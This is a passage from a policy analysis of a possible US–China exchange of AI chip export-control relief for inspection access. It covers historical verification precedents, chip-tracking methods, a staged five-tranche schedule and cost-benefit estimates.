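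In the long run, though, even a short delay could matter. In Epoch's most optimistic scenario for China, HBM production roughly doubles each year and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If American imports set this growth back by six months, Huawei's output in 2030 would be about 30 per cent lower, a loss of some 4.5 million from a midpoint of 15 million. That is slightly more than the 4.4 million imported chips in the earlier example.

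H200 imports seem unlikely to cause such a delay. China's memory makers would have a reason to expand even if Huawei bought less, because they also have customers in Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, which design AI chips and need HBM. Imported HBM would compete with CXMT directly and might slow it down more. Imported scanners might similarly weaken demand for Chinese ones, but Epoch doesn't expect Chinese scanners until after 2030, and ASML's machines would be making chips in the meantime. The substitution argument therefore supports selling China finished chips more than selling it the machines that make them.

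## Whether China would admit inspectors

China has let American officials check on some imported technology since 1998, including chipmaking tools. It usually resisted at first, and more than once it agreed after Washington linked the visits to trade. But those officials were checking American goods at addresses they already had. To count China's AI chips, inspectors would also need to see what Chinese companies make, in fabs that Beijing has good reason to hide from a government that sanctions them.

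### Supercomputers in the 1990s

Supercomputers raised much the same problem in the 1990s as AI chips do now, because a machine that forecasts the weather can also simulate a nuclear explosion. Time's *A Chinese Puzzle for Clinton* reports that George H. W. Bush, five days before he left office, went ahead with plans to sell China a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, despite vehement objections from the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies.

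Washington tried to manage the risk by attaching conditions. The U.S. House Select Committee's *High Performance Computers*, a chapter of the 1999 "Cox Report" on China's acquisition of American technology, describes some of the 36 safeguards that officials could add to a licence. These included daily inspection of the computer's usage logs, quarterly audits of the user by an independent consultant, visits at short notice and remote electronic monitoring. When the Hong Kong Observatory bought a Cray, according to Tech Monitor, the Americans insisted on cameras around the clock and allowed only a handful of officers with security clearance to use it, excluding one of the observatory's senior forecasters.

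These conditions resemble what inspectors would want in an AI data centre, but the Commerce Department mostly left exporters to enforce them. Its officials told auditors that they no longer reviewed usage logs, had made no short-notice visits and did no remote monitoring anywhere. China refused to allow visits, citing sovereignty. The House committee noted that China lost little by refusing. Washington had dropped the licence requirement for many civilian buyers in 1996, and exports of the newly exempt computers to China rose from 23 that year to 123 in 1997.

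Congress then required a check on every such computer sent to China and other countries of concern after 18 November 1997. In June 1998, China agreed to allow some visits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999), an audit by Congress's watchdog agency, reports that for the law's first year, American officials had checked 103 of the 199 computers shipped to the other countries, but only one of the 191 shipped to China. China refused visits to 105 computers that had left the United States before the June arrangement. Another 82 lacked the Chinese government certificate that the arrangement required.

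The House committee said China treated American requests as non-binding, insisted that a Chinese ministry conduct the check, and allowed no check later than six months after a computer arrived. It concluded that these conditions made the arrangement useless, which proved too harsh. Before the Clinton administration ended, the U.S. Commerce Department announced its 100th check in China and said most had been on supercomputers. It also said that agreement on the visits had taken more than 15 years to reach.

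The department's guidelines told officials to note each computer's serial number and ask who had remote access to it, which is much of what a chip registry would record. Officials usually couldn't tell what the computer had been calculating. Johnson (2000) of the GAO told the Senate that checks, as traditionally conducted, did not verify how buyers used the machines. This limitation matters less for a count of AI chips, which would need only a serial number and a location, than for a limit on training runs, which would also require some knowledge of what the chips were doing.

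### Visits in return for licences

In April 2004 the two countries' commerce ministries agreed on procedures for end-use visits. The Commerce Department hoped the understanding would increase high-technology exports to China, according to FreightWaves' *China to ease stance on U.S. export end-use checks*. That October Kenneth Juster, who ran BIS, told reporters that his teams were making their visits without "any resistance" and had found no diversions. USINFO's *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) includes a speech in which he said the United States could "be more flexible in our export licensing policy" with countries that allowed end-use checks, but not with those that refused them.

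The number of visits seems to have stayed small. Between fiscal years 2002 and 2007, the Commerce Department approved 1,466 licences for chipmaking equipment and materials for China, and 903 of them required a check after delivery. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) describes the checks on such goods as limited, but the department wouldn't let the auditors publish how many it had made. Under the 2004 procedures, a visit also depended on China's commerce ministry providing a statement about the buyer, so Beijing could prevent a check by withholding it.

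The Validated End-User programme, which began in June 2007, was closer to the trade considered here. A Chinese company that joined could import specified American tools and materials without a licence for each shipment. In return, it had to use them only for civilian purposes and keep records. It also had to consent in writing to periodic on-site reviews by the US government, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Validated End User Program FAQs*. Some companies could track customer orders so that American officials could check their customer lists. SMIC, whose fabs matter most today, was among the first five members, so it once agreed to American inspections in exchange for easier access to tools.

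But the Chinese government had not agreed. In October 2007, the month the first five companies joined, the commerce ministry barred Chinese organisations from hosting foreign officials for export-control investigations without its permission. It also asked Washington to admit no more companies until the two governments had settled the terms of the reviews. The GAO recommended suspending the programme in September 2008, and in December the Bureau of Industry and Security (2008) said it was considering a suspension. In January 2009 the two governments reached a classified agreement on reviews, which American officials then began, according to the GAO. The threat of suspension may have helped, but the terms are secret, so it is hard to know what either side conceded.

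The programme's relief was also modest, covering about 6 per cent of American chipmaking equipment exports to China in its first months, partly because suppliers preferred their existing licences. BIS closed the programme to foreign-owned chip plants in China at the end of 2025, as Digital Policy Alert records, which is how Samsung and SK Hynix lost the authorisation mentioned earlier. BIS can still attach checks to individual licences, but it gave up one of the few arrangements under which chipmakers had accepted reviews of whole facilities.

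### The Unverified List in 2022 and 2023

BIS later got China to allow more visits by threatening to put companies on the Entity List, a harsher penalty than the Unverified List. BIS can put a foreign company on the Unverified List when it can't confirm that the company is what it claims to be. Exporters then can't use licence exemptions for that company and must obtain extra assurances from it. The Entity List is harsher because exporters need licences to supply the companies on it, and BIS often refuses them.

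Checks in China had stalled by early 2022, and some of the companies affected blamed the pandemic. BIS put 33 Chinese organisations on the Unverified List that February. On 7 October, it announced its first broad controls on AI chips. The same day, it published a memorandum by Matthew Axelrod, its head of export enforcement, that set two deadlines. If a government prevented a check for 60 days after BIS requested it, BIS would begin moving the company onto the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, it would begin moving the company onto the Entity List.

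| Date | Chinese organisations added to the Unverified List | Removed after checks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 | 33 | 0 |
| October 2022 | 31 | 9 |
| December 2022 | 0 | About 25 |
| August 2023 | 0 | 27 |

China's commerce ministry cooperated with the checks that autumn, and in December, within ten weeks of the memorandum, BIS began removing the companies that had passed. In the same announcement, it moved nine Russian organisations to the Entity List because Moscow was still preventing checks. The Chinese ministry welcomed the August 2023 removals, which came days before Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, visited China.

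This is the best recent evidence that China will exchange access for relief. It is also evidence that pressure works, because Washington lifted only restrictions it had imposed because checks had not been done. Both sides could settle the matter company by company without signing anything new. But the access was limited. BIS wanted to confirm that particular companies were genuine and were using American goods as declared. It did not obtain a right to arrive unannounced, read the logs of chipmaking tools or look for Chinese-made chips.

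A successful visit also gave a company only limited protection. BIS put Yangtze Memory, a large Chinese maker of memory chips, on the Unverified List in October 2022. In December it added the company to the Entity List for a different reason, the risk that it would pass American technology to Huawei and others. In a larger deal, Chinese fabs would want assurance that they wouldn't be sanctioned on other grounds after admitting inspectors.

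The visits still depend on Beijing. *Technology Restrictions Have Become a Central Instrument of Economic Statecraft* (Esposito and Sergi, 2026) notes that inspecting equipment in China requires official approval and can take weeks. A fab can't easily hide a scanner in that time, but it could change what the scanner is used to make.

### International inspectors

China has accepted more inspection from international bodies than from Washington. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and has since received hundreds of inspections. The convention's inspectors visit declared chemical plants, including commercial ones, to check that nobody is making weapons there. They also monitor the destruction of munitions that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War, a cleanup that China wants for its own reasons.

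In the 1980s China volunteered some of its civilian nuclear facilities for IAEA safeguards. It didn't have to, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows it nuclear weapons. China decides which sites are eligible, and the agency then picks a few. Russia sold China centrifuges for a uranium enrichment plant at Hanzhong in the 1990s, and China put the plant under safeguards. This case is particularly relevant to a chip deal because a foreign government supplied a sensitive production technology and international inspectors gained access to the plant that used it. But China already had nuclear weapons and other enrichment plants that inspectors couldn't visit, so Hanzhong revealed little about its military capability.

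China has been much warier of inspections that could reach its nuclear weapons programme. In the 1996 negotiations on a nuclear test ban, it held out for a rule that would make on-site inspections harder to approve. The final text requires 30 votes from a 51-member council to approve an inspection. In 2020 China refused to join the United States and Russia in talks on limiting nuclear arsenals, arguing that its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. It held one round of arms control consultations with the United States in November 2023, then suspended them in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

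McGuire thinks Beijing would treat limits on AI as a form of arms control. He says Beijing has a poor record of keeping arms control commitments, and that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. Some of these strategists think the Soviet Union's concessions to Washington contributed to its decline. It would be hard to persuade them to accept foreign inspectors counting Huawei's processors.

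China has admitted inspectors to chemical plants, an enrichment plant and some companies that import American technology, which counts against McGuire's claim that an AI agreement would be impossible to verify. He could fairly reply that none of these inspections limited something China badly wanted to build.

### How much an inspector would learn

Political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman offer an explanation that fits both China's acceptances and its refusals. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), they argue that monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is keeping its promises, but not so much that it endangers the state. A deal is possible only if

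access needed to verify ≤ access the inspected state can safely allow

Some agreements never satisfy this condition, even when both sides would gain from having fewer weapons. One of the paper's cases is Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War. Inspectors had to go almost everywhere to be sure that Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons, but what they learned about his security services and military sites could also help an enemy attack him. Cooperating fully was dangerous for him even after he had destroyed most of the weapons.

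China's nuclear force was small for decades and relied on concealment to survive an attack, so inspectors who located the missiles would have made the force more vulnerable. A commercial chemical plant has secrets too, but the country's survival doesn't depend on them. By this reasoning, China's willingness to admit inspectors to a fab would depend largely on what else they could learn there.

| What inspectors might see | What Washington could do with it |
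|---|---|
| Yields | Judge which controls are working and tighten them |
| Process recipes | Help a competitor, or predict SMIC's next advance |
| Parts from disguised or sanctioned suppliers | Close the supply route |
| Customers' names | Sanction those that buy for the military |

Some of these discoveries would hurt the fab more than the Chinese state. SMIC would lose commercially if a rival learned its manufacturing recipes. Beijing would probably worry more about suppliers, since one inspection could expose a supply route that serves many fabs. Washington could promise not to base sanctions on inspectors' findings, but its officials could later claim to have learned the same things from another source.

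Military customers may be less of an obstacle to inspection than they seem. The GAO noted in 2008 that weapons generally use older chips. If that is still mostly true, many military orders go to older fabs, which inspectors counting AI chips would have less reason to enter. But China's armed forces also want AI, and the processors for it would come from the same advanced production lines as everyone else's.

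### Chinese objections to American monitoring

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" security risks in the H20, a chip that Washington had just agreed to let the company sell there again. The regulator cited calls in Congress for chips that report their location, and claims by American experts that the technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The regulator didn't publish evidence of any, and the accusation also suited Beijing's wish to steer companies towards Chinese chips. But Esposito and Sergi report that concerns about Nvidia's tracking capabilities were still causing friction in 2026.

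An inspection deal that put American sensors in SMIC's fabs would face the same suspicion, and China has much more to protect in a fab than in a data centre that runs H20s. Beijing objected to hidden functions in a chip designed in America, so the dispute doesn't show that it would reject every device. A camera or counter would at least be easier to defend if Chinese engineers had taken it apart and it was on a machine with no outside connection.

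Chinese scholars have objected to inspection more directly. Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) criticises a draft American rule, since withdrawn, that would have allowed chip exports worldwide on conditions that grew stricter with the size of the purchase. It warns that Washington might monitor chips throughout their working lives and send officials into foreign data centres to read operating logs. It argues that this would challenge the host country's sovereignty and turn its infrastructure into an American "enclave". The scholars were writing about data centres in places like Europe and South-East Asia, but they would presumably object even more strongly to similar visits in China.

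They also complain that the transparency would be largely one-way. That objection doesn't rule out an agreement in which Chinese inspectors also visited American sites, though Beijing might still reject one. Reciprocal visits would be easier for Beijing to present at home as a deal between equals.

Reciprocal inspections of fabs could also reveal more to China than to the United States. A Chinese inspector in an advanced fab in Arizona could learn about processes ahead of SMIC's, whereas American inspectors would mostly see processes that TSMC had already surpassed. Visits to data centres would be more balanced, because inspectors from both countries could count processors without learning how they were made, though American AI companies would still worry about the models stored there. If reciprocity would persuade Beijing, data centres are a better place to start than fabs.

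### Ways to reveal less

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a country protect sensitive information while inspectors check its compliance. Any member can request a "challenge" inspection of a site in another member state, declared or not. The host must let the team inside the site within 108 hours of its arrival in the country, but can limit what the team sees, which the convention calls managed access. The host may put away sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may also let inspectors choose some rooms at random instead of seeing them all, and restrict chemical tests to whether banned substances are present. If it withholds access, it must make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way.

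The convention also offers some protection against a host that tries to empty the building. Within 12 hours of the team's arrival, the host must start recording every vehicle that leaves the site. At a data centre, inspectors could use such a record to look for trucks that might have carried chips away.

China has accepted all these rules as a member. But no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how the rules would work in practice. In a fab, managers could cover control screens and recipe files while inspectors read serial numbers and checked seals. The covers might also hide an undeclared machine, so inspectors would need the right to look behind some covers chosen at random.

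Beijing might prefer neutral inspectors from an international body to BIS employees, and the IAEA already lets governments reject individual inspectors. But neutrality is hard to guarantee. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspection agency in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's government. Iranian officials have voiced a similar suspicion about the purpose of visits to their bombed nuclear sites. In addition, most people who can read a scanner's logs learned to do so in the chip industry, often at firms in the countries that impose the controls.

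Inspectors might see still less if sensors reported only totals, such as the number of wafers that went through a scanner in a month. But totals can reveal more than they seem to. Suppose a fab reports that it processed 10,000 wafers with 140 processor dies on each, and a packaging plant reports 280,000 finished chips with two dies apiece. Ignoring losses in packaging, anyone can work out the yield:

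(280,000 × 2) ÷ (10,000 × 140) = 40 per cent

The inspectors would have learned the fab's yield, one of its main secrets, from two numbers. The fab could avoid this by declaring only that its yield was between 20 and 60 per cent, but that would make the count much less reliable. The inspectors would know only that the same 10,000 wafers had produced between 140,000 and 420,000 chips. If the true yield was 60 per cent and the fab declared 280,000 chips, it could hide 140,000. At half the computing power of an H100 each, the hidden chips would equal 70,000 H100s. A thousand H100s are enough for the largest training run that the MIRI draft permits.

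A sealed device could compare the figures and report only whether they matched. Between 1996 and 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed a similar system for plutonium, which took measurements behind an "information barrier" and showed inspectors only whether the material met agreed criteria. They never put it into use. The hard part is making a device that both sides trust, because whoever builds it could make it leak secrets or always report a match. The two governments could build several copies together, choose at random which to install, and each take apart some of the rest. A device for a fab would also need to be updated more often than one for plutonium, because chip designs and production methods change every year or two.

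The earlier illustration shows why less access can still make a better bargain. Suppose China's loss from admitting inspectors who read complete fab logs were 12 instead of 6. Relief worth 10 would no longer be enough. If sensors and managed access reduced that loss to 4, China would gain 6. The United States would learn less, so inspection might be worth 12 to it instead of 15, but it would still gain 2 after giving up 10. If the limits on access reduced the value of inspection below 10, Washington should keep the controls and forgo inspection.

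### Which kinds of access have a precedent

| Access in China | Precedent | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to imported goods | American end-use checks since 1998 | Surprise, and a right to visit without Beijing's approval |
| Reviews of a chipmaker's records | Validated End-User programme, from 2009 | Broad coverage, and published terms |
| Routine visits to declared civilian plants | Chemical weapons inspectors and the IAEA | Access to fabs or data centres |
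| Challenge inspections | China accepted them in the chemical weapons treaty | Any use so far |
| A registry of Chinese-made AI chips, open to foreigners | None | |
| Continuous monitoring of tools in a Chinese fab by a foreign government | None | |

Beijing would most easily allow more of what it has already allowed, such as visits to imported H200s and scanners. ASML's engineers already enter Chinese fabs to service machines, so the presence of foreigners isn't the main obstacle. Those engineers work for a supplier that the fab needs and that has a commercial reason to keep the fab's secrets.

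China has let international inspectors examine goods its own companies make, but only chemicals and nuclear material. It did so under treaties or agreements that had many other members or were with a long-established agency. It has no comparable arrangement for chips.

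## How a staged exchange could work

An exchange could begin with China letting inspectors visit imported chips, the access Beijing would find easiest to grant, in return for relief that Washington can easily withdraw. Access to fabs and the sale of longer-lasting goods would come later, so that each side risked only one stage at a time. Safeguards built into the chips might reduce the risk further.

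### Safeguards in the chips

Governments can loosen export rules for chips that are harder to smuggle or misuse. Burga proposed such a scheme in *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* (Institute for Progress, 2025). American rules at the time let companies in many countries each buy the equivalent of 1,700 H100s a year without a licence. Burga wanted to cut this to 200 in countries with a high risk of smuggling, such as Malaysia and Singapore, unless BIS had certified the chips as highly secure. To get a certificate, the maker would have to show either that BIS could regularly confirm that the chip wasn't in a forbidden country or that its performance would drop sharply if someone misused it. The safeguards would also have to be costly to bypass, and BIS could revoke the certificate if they failed.

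Burga says that such chips should not go to China or Russia, because a determined government might defeat the safeguards. Belfield is more open to selling modified chips to countries that can't buy normal ones, and suggests limiting how fast the chips can exchange data. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but very slow ones to the outside. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, but couldn't efficiently join thousands of other chips in a large training run.

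"Offline licensing" would come closer to letting Washington recover a chip than a revoked certificate or a slow connection would. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a system in which each chip could perform only a set number of operations before an outside authority had to renew its licence. If China shut out the inspectors, Washington could stop renewing the licences. It could then withdraw a delivered chip nearly as easily as a rented one, unless Chinese engineers forged a licence.

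This technology isn't ready. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that those most useful for treaties are the least mature. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure way to count operations on the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop, then another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers started in early 2027, the first such chips would appear between mid-2028 and early 2031. Scher and Thiergart think engineers might need less than two years to design and test one version of a secure processor that could be attached to existing chips.

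Nvidia and Beijing would probably both object to a kill switch in exported chips. In August 2025 Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Export Compliance Daily, *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips*, 2025). China's internet regulator had just summoned the company over alleged backdoors. Scher and colleagues suggest a reciprocal version, in which each government could permanently shut down the other's large clusters. That would be fairer, but it is hard to imagine either government giving its rival such power over its AI industry.

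Ansari argues that because designers can't make tampering impossible, they should aim to make it visible, as the IAEA does with its seals. But someone has to check the seals, so hardware safeguards on chips in China would work best alongside inspectors and couldn't replace them.

### Checks that could begin within a year

Simpler methods are closer to being usable. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) examine ten that they think governments or companies could introduce within about a year. These methods check where a chip is, who owns or rents it, or what it is used for. The ratings below are the researchers' judgements, not the results of tests.

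| Check | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Yes | High | High |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | In similar forms | Medium | Moderate |
| Random requests to return chips | No | High | Moderate |
| Location from response times | No | High | Low |
| Audit of computing power rented to each customer | No | Medium | Moderate |
| Comparing a customer's declared use with its business | In similar forms | Low | Low |

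A server at a known place can estimate a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip is at most 400 kilometres from the server. A cryptographic key in the chip shows that the right chip answered. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers. The highest annual figure is less than the price of 350 H200s.

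Random returns are cruder. BIS would name some serial numbers, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to an American embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the disruption would be small. The sample needn't be large either. If 5 per cent of a company's chips are missing, the chance that a random sample of 60 includes at least one of them is:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent

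If only 1 per cent are missing, BIS would need to ask for about 300.

Inspectors who visit a data centre may see fake equipment. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, a server maker, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the men set up non-working copies of the missing servers, with serial-number stickers, and that one man posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check that the equipment works, and suggest using a chip's cryptographic key to verify its identity.

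On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets them show BIS which chips they have and where, and it already covers more than 100,000 processors, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that Nvidia hasn't said when the requirement starts or what happens to companies that refuse. The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of tracking.

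Fleet Intelligence would not make chip sales reversible, because it can't switch a chip off (Jacobs, *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*). It also suits the H200 less well than newer chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the software's cryptographic identity check works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations.

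### What the checks would miss in China

These methods mainly show whether a chip has gone to China illegally. In one recent case, servers with Blackwell chips shipped to a Malaysian customer turned up in a Shanghai data centre, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. In an exchange, the chips would be in China legally, and inspectors would want to know which building they were in. Burga says response times locate a chip only to within tens or hundreds of miles, so they might not distinguish a Shanghai company's data centre from a military one nearby. The timing servers would also have to be in or near China, and anyone who took control of one could falsify its results.

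A bigger problem is that all of this covers only exported chips. Epoch's figures imply that China will make the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s this year, and Washington has no sales records or cryptographic keys for those chips. Random returns could still work for Huawei's chips if China supplied a registry of their serial numbers, but inspectors couldn't tell whether the registry was complete without counting chips as they left the factories.

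### An exchange in five tranches

The exchange below combines the access and relief discussed so far to illustrate how staging might work. No government or researcher has proposed it, and its dates and quantities are only examples. In each period, relief would begin once inspectors had the required evidence.

| Period | Access delivered | Relief released | Evidence required | If China breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
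| Months 1–6 | Registry of imported AI chips, and visits to the data centres that hold them | Rented computing power abroad, up to 200,000 H100-equivalents | Serial numbers match sellers' records, and inspectors find a random sample of chips | Providers close the accounts |
| Months 7–12 | Registries of Chinese-made AI chips and of all chipmaking tools, with visits to check them | Servicing of DUV machines, licensed for three months at a time | Tool registry matches foreign suppliers' delivery records | Licences expire |
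| Months 13–24 | Inspectors count chips at packaging plants | 250,000 stacks of HBM a month | Finished and scrapped chips account for the memory delivered | Next month's memory doesn't ship |
| Months 25–48 | Tool monitoring in advanced fabs, and challenge inspections | 500,000 stacks of HBM a month | Fab records agree with the packaging counts | Memory and servicing stop |
| From month 49 | All of the above continues | Two named DUV scanners a year, but no EUV | 24 months of unbroken fab monitoring | No more scanners, memory or servicing |

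Rented computing power comes first partly because the chips are outside China. Auditors could read the providers' bills without Beijing's permission and calculate how much each customer had used:

operations = peak speed × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

ASML can service most Chinese DUV machines today, so servicing is useful as relief only if the MATCH Act becomes law. Otherwise Washington would need another offer for months 7 to 12, perhaps a higher limit on rented chips. H200s aren't in the table because Beijing already limits them, though Washington could add some if Beijing asked.

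In exchange for access to factories, the United States would mainly offer HBM because the Chinese government has asked for it. A single American licence could cover a year of monthly deliveries and make each delivery depend on the inspectors' latest report, so Congress would need only one notice a year. Inspectors could also use the memory deliveries to check how many chips a plant had made. At four stacks a chip, 250,000 stacks are enough for 62,500 chips, and at the packaging yield that Epoch assumes, 50,000 of those would work. If the plant could show only 40,000 working chips and 12,500 scrapped ones, inspectors would ask about the other 10,000. The check would be weaker for chips with Chinese memory, because inspectors wouldn't have an independent record of how much memory the plant had received.

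Inspectors might not need to enter the packaging plants every day. Scher and colleagues note that the INF Treaty allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of former missile factories for 13 years, and to weigh and sometimes x-ray vehicles large enough to carry a missile. Chips are much easier to hide than missiles, so inspectors would have to search smaller loads too, or visit the packaging lines at random times.

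The order would also give China some protection from a change of American president. If the exchange began in January 2028, the next president would take office in month 13. By then inspectors would have visited fabs to check the tool registry, but tool monitoring, which reveals much more, would still be a year away. The first scanner could ship in January 2032, just after the MATCH Act would expire.

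### When a fab refuses an inspector

Suppose that at the end of month 30 inspectors arrive at an advanced SMIC fab to read the monitoring equipment, and the managers turn them away. A clock starts:

- Within 36 hours, China must acknowledge the complaint.
- By day 5, it must explain the refusal and let the inspectors in. Otherwise, memory deliveries pause.
- By day 14, foreign providers suspend Chinese customers' rented chips.
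- By day 30, Washington may end the exchange. In any case, it doesn't renew the servicing licences when they next expire.

The first two deadlines come from Scher and colleagues' draft agreement, which does not attach an automatic penalty to them. The others are illustrative. The pause on memory has to be automatic because two governments cannot settle a dispute by majority vote, and the JCPOA's 24 days would give a fab too long to change its records. A refusal may have an innocent cause, such as a chemical leak, so the early penalties are easy to reverse. If the inspectors got in on day 6, China would lose about a day of deliveries.

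If the inspectors never got in, China would keep any models it had trained on rented chips, and its scanners would be in good repair, though it would have no new ones. It would also have received six million stacks of HBM, at 250,000 a month for a year and then 500,000 a month for six months. At the rates used earlier, that is enough to make chips equivalent to 600,000 H100s, about two-thirds of what Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026.

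The United States would keep its copies of the registries, 18 months of packaging counts and six months of fab records. This information would gradually go out of date, but Washington would still know much more than it does now, and the tool registry would still help analysts estimate the most that China's declared fabs could produce.

A discrepancy in the chip count would be harder to handle than a refusal to admit inspectors. Ten thousand missing chips could mean diversion or sloppy records, and an automatic penalty would punish both. The two governments could allow a margin of error, but a cheater could then divert chips up to that limit.

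China would need similar protection. If Washington stopped memory shipments while inspectors were still reporting full compliance, China could bar the inspectors from its packaging plants and fabs the same day, but it couldn't take back what they had already learned.

### Whether the United States comes out ahead

For Washington, the exchange is worthwhile if

V × T > C + p × L

where V is the yearly value of access, T is how many years the access can be expected to last, and C is the cost of the capability transferred even if China complies. The chance that China defects is p, and L is the further loss from whatever Washington can't recover.

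In the earlier illustration, inspection was worth 15 to the United States, or 3 a year for five years. The favourable case below keeps that value. The unfavourable case assumes that Washington already knows more from satellites and spies, that China is more likely to defect, and that the same relief comes in a different order, with the scanners first. Both cases assume the exchange lasts through its first year.

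| | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly value of access (V) | 3 | 2 |
| Chance of defection in each later year | 10% | 30% |
| Expected years of access, out of five (T) | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Cost under compliance (C) | 6 | 6 |
| Chance of defection before the end (p) | 34% | 76% |
| Further loss after defection (L) | 4 | 8 |
| Value of access (V × T) | 12.3 | 5.5 |
| Total cost (C + p × L) | 7.4 | 12.1 |

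The favourable version passes the test comfortably, and the other version fails badly. The test slightly overstates the downside of the staged version, because an early end would cancel some of the deliveries counted in C.

If access is worth 3 a year and the further loss is 8, Washington breaks even at a yearly defection risk of about 18 per cent. If staging halves that loss, the break-even risk rises to about 27 per cent. Staging therefore helps a government that values inspection and is moderately worried about cheating, but not one that values inspection at only 1 a year, because even five full years of access would be worth less than the cost of compliance.

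### China's side of the test

China must make the same calculation from its own side. The relief it can expect must be worth more than what it loses from inspections that go as agreed, plus the further loss from secrets it can't take back if Washington cancels, multiplied by the chance that Washington does.

If relief is worth 2 a year and Washington has a 20 per cent chance of cancelling in each year after the first, China can expect about 6.7 over five years, as calculated earlier. The chance of cancellation before the end is about 59 per cent. With managed access, the inspections cost China 4. Suppose that a cancellation would cost it another 3, because Washington could use the inspectors' findings to choose new controls:

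4 + 0.59 × 3 ≈ 5.8

China should accept. But if inspectors read the fab logs in the first months, the further loss might be 6, which would bring the total loss to about 7.5, and China should refuse.

Each step has to pass this test, as well as the exchange as a whole, because China can stop after any tranche. Without breaking any rule, it could open data centres and packaging plants, receive a year's worth of memory, then refuse to allow tool monitoring in its fabs. Washington would still have gained something, but not the fab records it needs to check the packaging counts. The memory deliveries therefore double in month 25, to make that step worth taking by itself for China.

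### What staging cannot fix

Scanners are the largest reward in the exchange, and China would have to wait four years for them. At a 20 per cent yearly risk of cancellation after the first year, the exchange has only a 41 per cent chance of surviving into its fifth year, so a promised scanner is worth less than half as much to China as one delivered today. If Washington made the final tranche larger to compensate, China would have a strong reason to comply until it arrived and a weaker one afterwards. Delivering two scanners a year would spread out the temptation to stop complying but not remove it, because China would eventually have enough scanners. After that, Washington's main leverage would come from servicing them, and that leverage would weaken over time.

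Staging also wouldn't reveal a fab that China never declared. Avellar and Grunewald recall that the IAEA's early inspections concentrated on known facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. A registry of imported tools would help, because inspectors could ask about any scanner that suppliers had delivered but China hadn't listed. They would have no such record for Chinese-made tools. Challenge inspections require some idea of where to look, which would have to come from satellites, spies or defectors. Scher and colleagues also warn that a staged schedule gives governments more opportunity to hide chips and set up secret data centres. In this example, China wouldn't have to list its own chips until month 7.

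The relief may also lose its value while talks continue. In Epoch's model, the number of wafers CXMT starts for HBM each month more than triples between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. If talks began in 2027 and took two years, the first foreign memory would arrive in 2030, and Beijing might no longer need it enough to open a packaging plant to inspectors. Washington could offer newer types of HBM, which would be more valuable to China, but they would also do more harm to the United States by letting Huawei build better chips.
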